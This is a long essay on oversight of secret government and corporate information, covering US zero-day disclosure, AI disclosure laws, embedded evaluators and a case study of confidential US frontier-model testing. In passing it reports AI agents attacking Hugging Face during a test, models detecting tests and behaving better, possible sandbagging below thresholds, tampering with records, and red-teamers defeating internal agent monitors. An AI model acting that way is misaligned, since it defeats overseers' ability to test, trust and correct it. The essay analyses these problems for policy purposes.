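A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw in software that its maker does not know about. A government that finds one can tell the maker, who can then protect everyone who uses the software. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into other people's computers, but its own citizens then remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

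Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the procedure as follows:

1. An agency that finds a flaw sends a description to the secretariat of a review board and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
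3. The agency that found the flaw can bring in experts to support its recommendation. If the agencies cannot agree, the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out.
5. If the board chooses secrecy, it looks at the flaw again every year. If it learns that criminals or a foreign government are using the flaw, it has one business day to reconsider.

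The board can also choose to tell only selected organisations about the flaw, or limit how agencies may use it. Its members include the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. Some mainly attack computer systems and others mainly defend them, so the board hears both sides. But every member is part of the government, and nobody on the board represents the hospitals, companies and ordinary people who use the software.

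The United States Government's (2017) charter favours disclosing a software flaw unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. Its criteria cover how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether users would install a fix. The board weighs these against the flaw's value for spying and law enforcement, and the effects on American business and foreign relations. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that officials can judge the danger reliably. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to find out how many medical devices or bank machines contain a piece of its code.

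The US government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in secret in 2010 to decide whether to disclose software flaws it found or keep them for its own use. It revealed the process in 2014 while denying a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic. Officials assured the public that the process was biased towards disclosure, but did not mention that agencies had failed to follow it between 2010 and 2013. According to Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, only the NSA had been reviewing the flaws it found, and it had done so internally.

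For years the government said it disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviewed, without saying how many that was. The first published count came in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new and ten had been reviewed before. The number that makers had since repaired was unknown, because the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

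The page does not give the number withheld. If the old 90 per cent figure still held, 39 disclosures would imply only about four refusals that year, but outsiders cannot check this. The ten older flaws show that the board had kept some flaws secret for at least a year. It is hard to see what danger justifies hiding the total, since publishing it would not tell an enemy which software to repair.

An agency does not have to submit a flaw to the board for review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or got it from a foreign government under a similar understanding. It must still tell the board how many flaws it has left out. Congress's intelligence committees receive a classified report with the totals, but an aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 page, said that even the classified versions did not allow proper oversight. The duty to report to Congress is the only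 part of the process that is in law. A president can change the rest and need only notify the committees.

Keeping a software flaw secret would do the public little harm if nobody else ever found it. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* cites some evidence for this from RAND, a think tank, which found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. But a government can also lose its own secrets. Hackers stole an NSA tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix the month before, but many users had not installed it. In May, criminals used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. AI now makes it more likely that somebody else will find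 a flaw, which weakens the case for keeping it secret.

### Deadlines that the secret-holder cannot extend

Security researchers usually handle the same problem through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher privately tells the software's maker about a flaw and sets a date for publishing it. The maker gets time to fix the flaw but cannot keep it secret forever. Google's Project Zero, for example, adopted a standard 90-day deadline.

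According to *The AI Vulnerability Storm* (2026), a report by the software security company Sonatype, Anthropic set a 90-day deadline for disclosing flaws found by its Mythos model, with an optional 45-day extension. A flaw reported on 7 April 2026, the day of the first reports, would become public by about 20 August even with the extension. Under the American government's process, the board could have kept the same flaw secret by renewing the decision every year.

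A fixed publication date puts the burden on the party that wants more time, and outsiders do not have to judge the reason for the delay. The deadline fails when the software's maker cannot fix the flaw in time. According to *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026), Anthropic reported more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects within six weeks of announcing the model. Volunteers maintain many such projects, and if they cannot check and repair the flaws in time, publication will help attackers more than users. The government's board would also struggle, since it was set up to discuss flaws one by one.

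Anthropic also published hashes for some of the flaws it was keeping secret. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can work back from it to the text, but any change to the text produces a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can confirm that the company had it on the earlier date and has not altered it. Governments and companies could do the same with accident reports or cost estimates. But a hash does not prove that a document is true, or that its owner has not left out a more embarrassing one.

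### Inspectors and redacted reports

When a secret cannot be released soon, somebody has to read it in private. The Tshwane Principles would give an independent oversight body access to every document, site and person it needs, at any level of classification. Its members might need security clearances, but the institutions they oversee should not vet them. The body would publish regular reports and make the final decision on what they contained.

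Sagar objects that cleared overseers merely ask the public to trust someone else. Letting an inspector publish a conclusion over the government's objection answers part of this, because that inspector has more power than one who can only complain to a minister. The Principles would also let a legislature release information that the executive wants to withhold. But legislators who use this power may make a mistake they cannot undo, and officials may respond by telling them less next time.

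In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee does not have the final say over publishing its own reports. It reads secret material and replaces sensitive passages in its reports with asterisks, but the prime minister must clear each report before publication. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. It was published in July 2020, seven months after a general election, so voters could not read it before they voted.

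Redaction works best when someone independent compares the published text with the original and can tell readers whether the redactions change the meaning, without revealing what was removed. In the United States, Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act in 1974 so that judges could read classified documents in private and decide whether an agency had withheld them properly. But judges often defer to the agency because they doubt their ability to predict what an enemy could do with the information. A technically trained reviewer would depend less on the agency's explanation.

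Companies could use the same method for safety reports. The reviewer would see both the full and redacted versions and publish an opinion on whether each deletion had a security reason, whether the remaining text was misleading, and whether the full version supported its conclusions. The company could still mislead the reviewer by keeping bad news out of the full version, so the reviewer would also need to question staff and see the underlying records.

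### Verifying a warhead without learning its design

Arms control has produced a more ambitious idea. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle warheads. Each needs to know that the other is not dismantling fakes, but neither will let a foreign inspector measure a real warhead, since the measurements could reveal the design. In 2014 physicists in Princeton published a way around this, borrowing from "zero-knowledge" proofs in cryptography, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In simplified form it works like this:

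1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that they have good reason to think is real, for example by picking a deployed missile at random.
2. The host country prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors. It secretly loads each with counts that are the reverse of the pattern a real warhead would produce, high where the warhead gives a low count and low where it gives a high one.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set to place behind the reference warhead and which behind the warhead they are testing.
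4. A beam of neutrons passes through both. If both warheads are real, the new counts and the loaded counts add up to the same total everywhere, so the inspectors see a flat reading that contains no information about the design.
5. If one is a fake, the totals differ. A host that loads one set to match a fake has a one-in-two chance of seeing the inspectors put it behind the reference warhead, where it would give the fraud away.

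After ten rounds, that kind of cheating would escape notice about once in a thousand attempts. In 2016 the team tested the method on blocks of metal in a laboratory, but no treaty has used it on a real warhead.

The inspector here is a rival who would gain from exposing a fraud. A Russian inspector has no reason to cover up for the Pentagon, whereas a committee of American legislators might be too friendly with their country's officials. Citizens who see none of the data can therefore be somewhat reassured if the rival is satisfied. However, the method cannot detect warheads hidden elsewhere, and it doesn't show citizens what the remaining weapons cost or who may fire them.

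AI has few equivalents to the physical checks used in nuclear inspections. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, whereas a test of an AI model can show that it has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A company also cannot prove that it has deleted a dangerous model, because it could have kept a copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

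Computer chips are easier to check than models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, most of which now sit in a few large data centres. Inspectors could monitor those centres for forbidden training runs. If nobody trusted the monitoring, a country could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they had no power, without revealing what they had been running. Barnett warns that states may refuse to admit inspectors to military data centres. Once a dangerous model exists, it can run on a few chips, so verification is much more useful before training than after it.

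### What the AI laws disclose

Legislators have mostly chosen a simpler approach, which is to require companies to write reports. The main laws divide the information between the public and officials:

| Law | What the public sees | What goes only to officials | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Each large developer's safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Incident reports, and regular summaries of the risks of internal use | No regulator, though the state can seek fines |
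| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Each large developer's safety framework | Incident reports | No regulator, though the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice | Summaries, where they help to reduce serious risks | Full safety frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents | The European Commission, which can restrict or withdraw a model |

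California lets companies black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The rule is good, but it does not require anyone outside the company to read both versions.

A company must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours. These deadlines are much shorter than OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion, but they do little good if the rules don't cover the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about. California's definition covers mainly deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developers in dangerous ways. The Medicare intrusion hurt nobody, so it probably would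 not have counted.

The rules on internal use are also vague. California requires summaries of the risks, normally every three months, and the European Code asks companies to describe how they have used their models, including to develop other models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that neither rule specifies what companies must reveal. A company could report that it uses a model "for research" without mentioning that the model works unsupervised for days.

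One proposal is a list of questions about four topics: what the model can do, what the company uses it for, what safeguards it has, and who controls it. The public would learn in general terms which tasks the model performs, how it scores on standard tests and which uses the company forbids. Regulators or trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details, such as how much computing power goes to internal models and where in the training process the company uses them. Test results would come out after each major update or every 90 days, whichever was sooner.

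This division would protect most real trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues admit that it cannot protect a company from a regulator that dislikes what it reads, but they argue that finding such problems early is in the company's own interest. That may be true of a dangerous fault, but it is less convincing for a profitable practice that mainly puts other people at risk, which is where a regulator is most needed.

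Even complete reports would not let California or New York stop anything. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* (April 2026) criticizes the public's having to rely on Anthropic's goodwill when it withheld Mythos Preview. It adds that European law requires companies to reduce serious risks without specifying by how much, so companies largely decide what is safe enough. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over such models that August, but it will struggle to prove that a company has broken such a loose standard.

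The article proposes letting regulators test a model before release and block the release if the model exceeds a risk limit set in law, such as a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. That would give officials a reason to read the reports and companies a reason to take them seriously. But the regulator would act only when a company wanted to release a model widely. Training, testing and internal use would continue as before, even though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

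The article's claim that no government could have intervened also looks too strong in hindsight. In June, the Commerce Department's export order took two Anthropic models offline without a public standard or a hearing. The US government therefore lacks rules for using its power more than it lacks the power itself. The confidential federal testing framework of 2026 is part of the same problem.

The same questions apply to Illinois's SB 315 and any later state bill. If a bill requires an audit, it matters who chooses the auditor, whether the auditor can see internal models, and whether a bad result obliges anyone to act.

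### Protecting employees who report danger

Reports and audits depend on what a company chooses to write down, but its employees may know what it left out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, therefore recommends protecting whistleblowers as part of a "trust but verify" approach. It also recommends safe harbours, meaning legal protection for outside researchers who test a model for dangers in good faith.

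SB 53 bars companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate it. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on their response to anyone who uses it. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who discovered the same danger might not qualify.

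That protection also does not extend to telling the press, so it would not have covered the employees who described their companies' unreleased models to Axios in November 2026. The Tshwane Principles go further for government staff and contractors. They would protect a disclosure to the public if overseers had ignored the complaint, if reporting it internally risked retaliation or the destruction of evidence, or if lives were in immediate danger. The person disclosing would have to reveal no more than necessary and reasonably believe that the benefit outweighed the harm. No employment contract could waive these rights, so an agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 could not be used to silence someone who met the conditions.

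An employee can report that a safety test was faked without explaining how to defeat the safeguard. Limiting how much whistleblowers reveal therefore addresses most of the concern a company might have about a frightened employee exposing its safeguards to criminals. Whistleblowers are still an unreliable check, because they come forward only when they recognise the danger and are willing to risk their careers.

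### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training and internal use, long before any law required a report. The evaluator could also notice things nobody had thought to put in a report, such as a safety team that managers routinely overrule.

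Earlier visits suggest that this can work. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. For a separate review of the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic gave METR internal documents and answered its questions. British and American government testers received non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters and found ways around them. The companies then used these findings to strengthen the filters.

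In all these cases the company wanted the faults found. An evaluator's independence matters more when a finding would delay a profitable product, but a company that invited an evaluator in can usually ask it to leave. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' cooperation, although it belongs to a government. Rost notes that the institute cannot demand access to a model or block a release, and that nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses it access.

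Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies "do the homework and grade the homework". Outside checkers help only if the company they check cannot dismiss them. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, stood to lose large fees if Enron dismissed it. In 2000 it earned about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to supervise auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

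A closer model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations its own inspectors at power plants and normally moves them after seven years at most so that they do not grow too close to the staff. The commission can also order a plant to shut down. Even so, the inspectors on site at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not discover that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Workers found the hole during repairs in March 2002.

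The value of the promises of September 2026 therefore depends on their terms. An overseer should ask who picks and pays the evaluators, whether they can see every internal model, and what they may publish without the company's approval. The overseer should also ask whether evaluators can take an urgent warning straight to a regulator, and whether the company must announce it if it ends the arrangement. A company that accepted strict terms on all these points would give up a good deal of control, but its reassurances would be much more credible than they are now.

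### When overseers cannot understand the system

All of these arrangements assume that a competent person who sees the secret will understand it. Rost argues that this is ceasing to be true of the most advanced AI. He gives six reasons why a system may be opaque, and thinks disclosure fully solves only the simplest, which is that a company is hiding something an expert could easily understand. His example is an American program that predicts whether criminals will reoffend. Its maker protects it as a trade secret, but anyone trained in statistics could assess it.

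Disclosure helps less when a regulator has too much to read, or when engineers turn a broad legal duty such as "fairness" into technical standards that few citizens can follow. Rost thinks disclosure fails when a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. He cites research in which models detected tests with about 80 per cent accuracy, so even an inspector with full access could be misled. He thinks it also fails when a company writes the safety standard, runs the test and interprets the result, because there is no outsider to disclose to.

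That last problem is institutional, and a law could fix it by creating an independent overseer. Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, but they make some evidence less reliable than other evidence. A model that behaves well in a test may have behaved differently in a customer's computer system last month, and records of what it did there already exist. Overseers can check those records, count accidents, and find out whether staff read the warnings and who ignored them. They can do this without understanding the model's reasoning, although a capable enough model might learn to tamper with the records too.

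Rost's evidence is limited. He rated six arrangements by himself and offers the results as hypotheses. His examples with the most capable AI also have the weakest institutions, so he cannot tell which explains their poor ratings. The US regulator of medical devices did well even though it supervises more than 1,250 products that use AI, but most of these are much simpler than a frontier model.

He also observes that a regulator can order a system to shut down without understanding how it works. The medical regulator agrees with a manufacturer in advance on which changes to an AI device are acceptable, and any other change requires a new review. A similar rule for frontier AI could stop a company from using a model internally if the model exceeded an agreed amount of computing power, if its monitoring failed, or if an agent broke into an outside system. A model that can recognise a test might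 deliberately keep its score below a limit, so these triggers should depend as far as possible on facts the model does not control.

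## A worked case: confidential US testing of frontier AI models

In 2026 the US government began reviewing frontier models for dangerous hacking skills, under rules it showed to some of the affected companies but not to the public.

### The order and the framework

President Trump signed the executive order behind the reviews on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required officials to build classified tests of how well a model can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials.

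The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so officials may see it well before the public does. Press accounts usually describe the period instead as 30 days before public release. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq.

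Officials finished the framework by 1 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that they went through it with invited companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish it. The order does not require publication. CBS News points out that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say who took part. Some companies disclose their participation anyway. In early September, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

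The government had been more open in the spring. In May, the Commerce Department's testing centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). The centre had published more than 40 evaluations when Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told it to stop publishing them in June, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from 8 November, confirms that the centre had stopped publishing, but not who gave the instruction. By then the centre had no permanent director, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

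Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of them blacked out. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for four agencies, withheld all 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office withheld them despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

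The refusal came with an index of the records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. One record is the framework, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft executive order from May. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release. The framework was still unpublished in early November, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

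### Congress and the White House Accord

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models in separate classified sessions, according to A News. Anthropic was then withholding Mythos Preview from the public. The briefings were among the first the two companies had given Congress on cyber threats. Staff could ask questions in private, but the companies chose what to tell them, and the framework did not yet exist.

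Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Congress had not seen the rules by 1 September. This is only one side's account, but in September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to inform Congress. Legislators began asking in August why the testing centre had stopped publishing.

Congress had some leverage to get an answer. In July the administration had launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws. It depends on a law, then due to lapse on 30 September, that protects companies from liability when they share information about those flaws. A senior official admitted that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Legislators could have demanded to see the rules in return for their votes, much as Engel bargained for a visit to Tennessee in 1945. But on 8 August, days after the White House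 had declined to describe the framework, the Senate voted to extend the law until December.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to police themselves. Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor could be a useful check on a company, but the accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press notes that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. The accord also gives outsiders no way to check the government's own tests.

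### Where the two sides disagree

The government justified withholding the records by citing national security, confidential business information, internal deliberations, legal advice, and the same 2015 law on sharing cyber information that protects GOLD EAGLE. A columnist at Semafor offers a more practical defence, arguing that early access to models gives the government a head start on new ways to attack and defend computers, an advantage it would want to keep private.

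The same columnist doubts there is much to hide yet, because nobody fully understands how these models work or can certify one as safe. If so, the secrecy may mainly conceal how little the tests can show, which voters would want to know.

Critics come from both left and right. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions sound. Nor, he argues, can they tell whether a company won approval through political connections or officials held back a model for political reasons. The conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen both signed the letter to the White House that Gold (2026) describes in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House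 AI framework*. The signatories fear that secrecy will reduce competition by entrenching the most powerful developers.

The government and its critics agree more than they appear to. Londoño accepts that the government should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and Protect Democracy says it is not seeking the classified tests or thresholds. Both disagree with the government about the rest of what it withholds, so an overseer should judge each part separately.

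| Part of the secret | Does a stated reason cover it? | Who authorised the secrecy? | Who can see it? | Who can act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test content | Yes | The president, in a published order | Security officials, and developers and researchers they choose | The NSA director, who decides which models are covered |
| Criteria | Perhaps the exact threshold, but not the procedure | The president for the threshold, officials for the rest | Officials and invited companies | Officials, who can change them |
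| Companies and trusted partners | Partly for the partners, hardly for the developers | Officials | Officials and the companies concerned | Officials and developers, who choose partners together |
| Results | Yes for unrepaired flaws, but not for the overall finding | Officials | Officials and the developer | The developer, which may delay a release |

### What the reasons cover

A 30-day review leaves time to consult a committee, so the need for speed doesn't justify secrecy here. The case for secrecy depends on what an attacker could learn from disclosure.

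There are good reasons to keep the test content confidential. Attackers might learn something from a detailed hacking test, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them.

Whether the exact threshold should be secret is harder to judge. A developer who knew it might keep a model just below it. But the order already lets officials share their assessments with developers, so hiding the threshold from everyone else does little to prevent this.

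The procedure would be of little use to an attacker, since it presumably covers how a company submits a model, how officials protect it and how they choose partners. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was unclassified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". But in October the government invoked the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. The official may have been wrong, or part of the document may be classified. Officials may also have classified it later, which American rules have long allowed under extra conditions, even after someone has requested a document. The government should at least say which explanation is correct.

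The government says it withholds the trusted partners' names because it derived them from confidential customer lists. A company may fairly object to revealing its customers to rivals, and a list of the banks with early access could help attackers identify those without it. Neither reason applies to the developers who submit models. Five of them had public testing agreements by May, and OpenAI announced its own participation.

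A report on results could reveal an unrepaired flaw, but it doesn't have to. The testing centre published more than 40 evaluations, so officials evidently once thought they could report findings safely. They might answer that newer models are better at hacking, and that even a general description of a model's skills would now give an enemy too much information. This would justify a shorter report, but not a refusal to disclose whether a review took place.

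### Who authorised the secrecy

The secrecy of the tests meets much of Thompson's standard for announced secrets. The president disclosed in a published order that the tests are classified, what they are for, and who decides. Citizens who dislike the arrangement can vote against him, and Congress can change it by law.

The order does not call the framework secret. The nondisclosure requirements it mentions concern how the government handles the models that companies hand over. Officials therefore seem to have decided to withhold the rules, and Congress has not voted on that decision.

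A government needs little special authority to examine something a company freely offers, so Protect Democracy goes too far when it claims on its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), that the process has no legal authority of any kind. The objection is much stronger if companies cannot really refuse. The order rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence, but Mondaq suggests that taking part may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that declines risks scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

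The export controls on Anthropic make that plausible. They came ten days after the president signed the order, and Protect Democracy says officials gave the company ninety minutes to comply. Other developers presumably noticed, so outsiders who learn that a company took part cannot tell whether it agreed with the process or was afraid to refuse.

The government says the record covering its legal authority is the draft order from May, which includes discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Officials can reasonably keep legal advice confidential while they are drafting an order, but they could name the law they finally relied on without revealing that advice. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of the two groups that led the letter to the White House, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

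### Who can see and who can act

The people who know most about the reviews are the officials who designed them and the companies that want to release their models. Both have reasons to call the process a success and little reason to point out that a test was too easy, which is a more serious weakness than any single missing document.

A bad result also does not oblige anyone to act. The NSA director can declare a model covered, but the order gives nobody the power to block the model, and the June export controls followed no public standard. The public therefore cannot know whether a bad result will stop anything, and companies have no assurance that a good one protects them.

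A judge in the lawsuit could read the framework in private and order the government to release all or part of it. Members of Congress could demand a copy or pass a law that sets the rules. Both know enough to ask good questions, since the index lists even the number of pages. The secret is therefore shallow, and overseers have much more information than most members of Congress had in 1944.

### Favouritism and public trust

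The White House showed the framework to a selected group of companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this helps the largest developers. The advantage may be modest for now, because the reviews would cover only the most advanced American models, according to a Politico report cited by Semafor. But a small developer that hopes to build such a model cannot plan for the rules without seeing them.

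The choice of trusted partners matters sooner, because a bank with early access can repair its systems before its competitors can. According to the index, officials were sending companies the names of approved partners from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. They may have been following a sensible draft, or handling the return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, which at first went only to partners approved by the government. The dates suggest that officials chose some partners before they had final rules for choosing them, though this does not prove favouritism.

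The letter to the White House warns that secrecy will probably reduce public trust. The experiments on government openness only weakly support that prediction. Unwarranted reassurance may be a greater danger. A customer who hears that the government reviewed Astra may assume officials found it safe, but the order requires tests only of hacking skills and does not mention biological weapons or whether a model obeys its developers. Protect Democracy adds that independent evaluators cannot tell whether the government tests for the kind of failure that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

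### The least disclosure that would help

The government could keep every test question secret and still answer most of these objections by disclosing four things:

1. **The framework.** Officials would black out only passages that could help an attacker, and a judge or independent reviewer would compare the two versions.
2. **The legal basis.** One sentence naming the law would be enough.
3. **A short entry for each covered model after its release.** It would give the developer's name, the dates of the review, what kinds of danger officials tested for, and whether they had an unresolved objection.
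4. **A fuller account for Congress.** A committee with cleared staff would see the results and the names of the trusted partners, while the public would see how officials choose partners.

Publishing the framework and its legal basis would let voters and legislators judge the rules. An entry for each model would show whether a company had released it over the government's objection. The committee could look for favouritism without exposing anyone's customer list. Congress would still have to pass a law to give anyone new power to stop a dangerous model.

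The main drawback is that some companies might stop volunteering. The public agreements in May suggest that most can tolerate being named, but a published objection could hurt a company's sales or share price. If companies left for that reason, Congress would have to choose between a confidential voluntary scheme and a compulsory one that reports to the public. That choice needs a vote, and legislators are unlikely to choose well unless they have read the rules.

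No public record shows how many models the government has reviewed, whether any crossed the threshold, or whether officials asked a company to delay one. There is no public evidence that a trusted partner got access through political favour, though the people best placed to notice would be the ones who benefited. The procedure in the seven pages may be careful, or it may require very little of anyone, as the Semafor columnist's doubts suggest.
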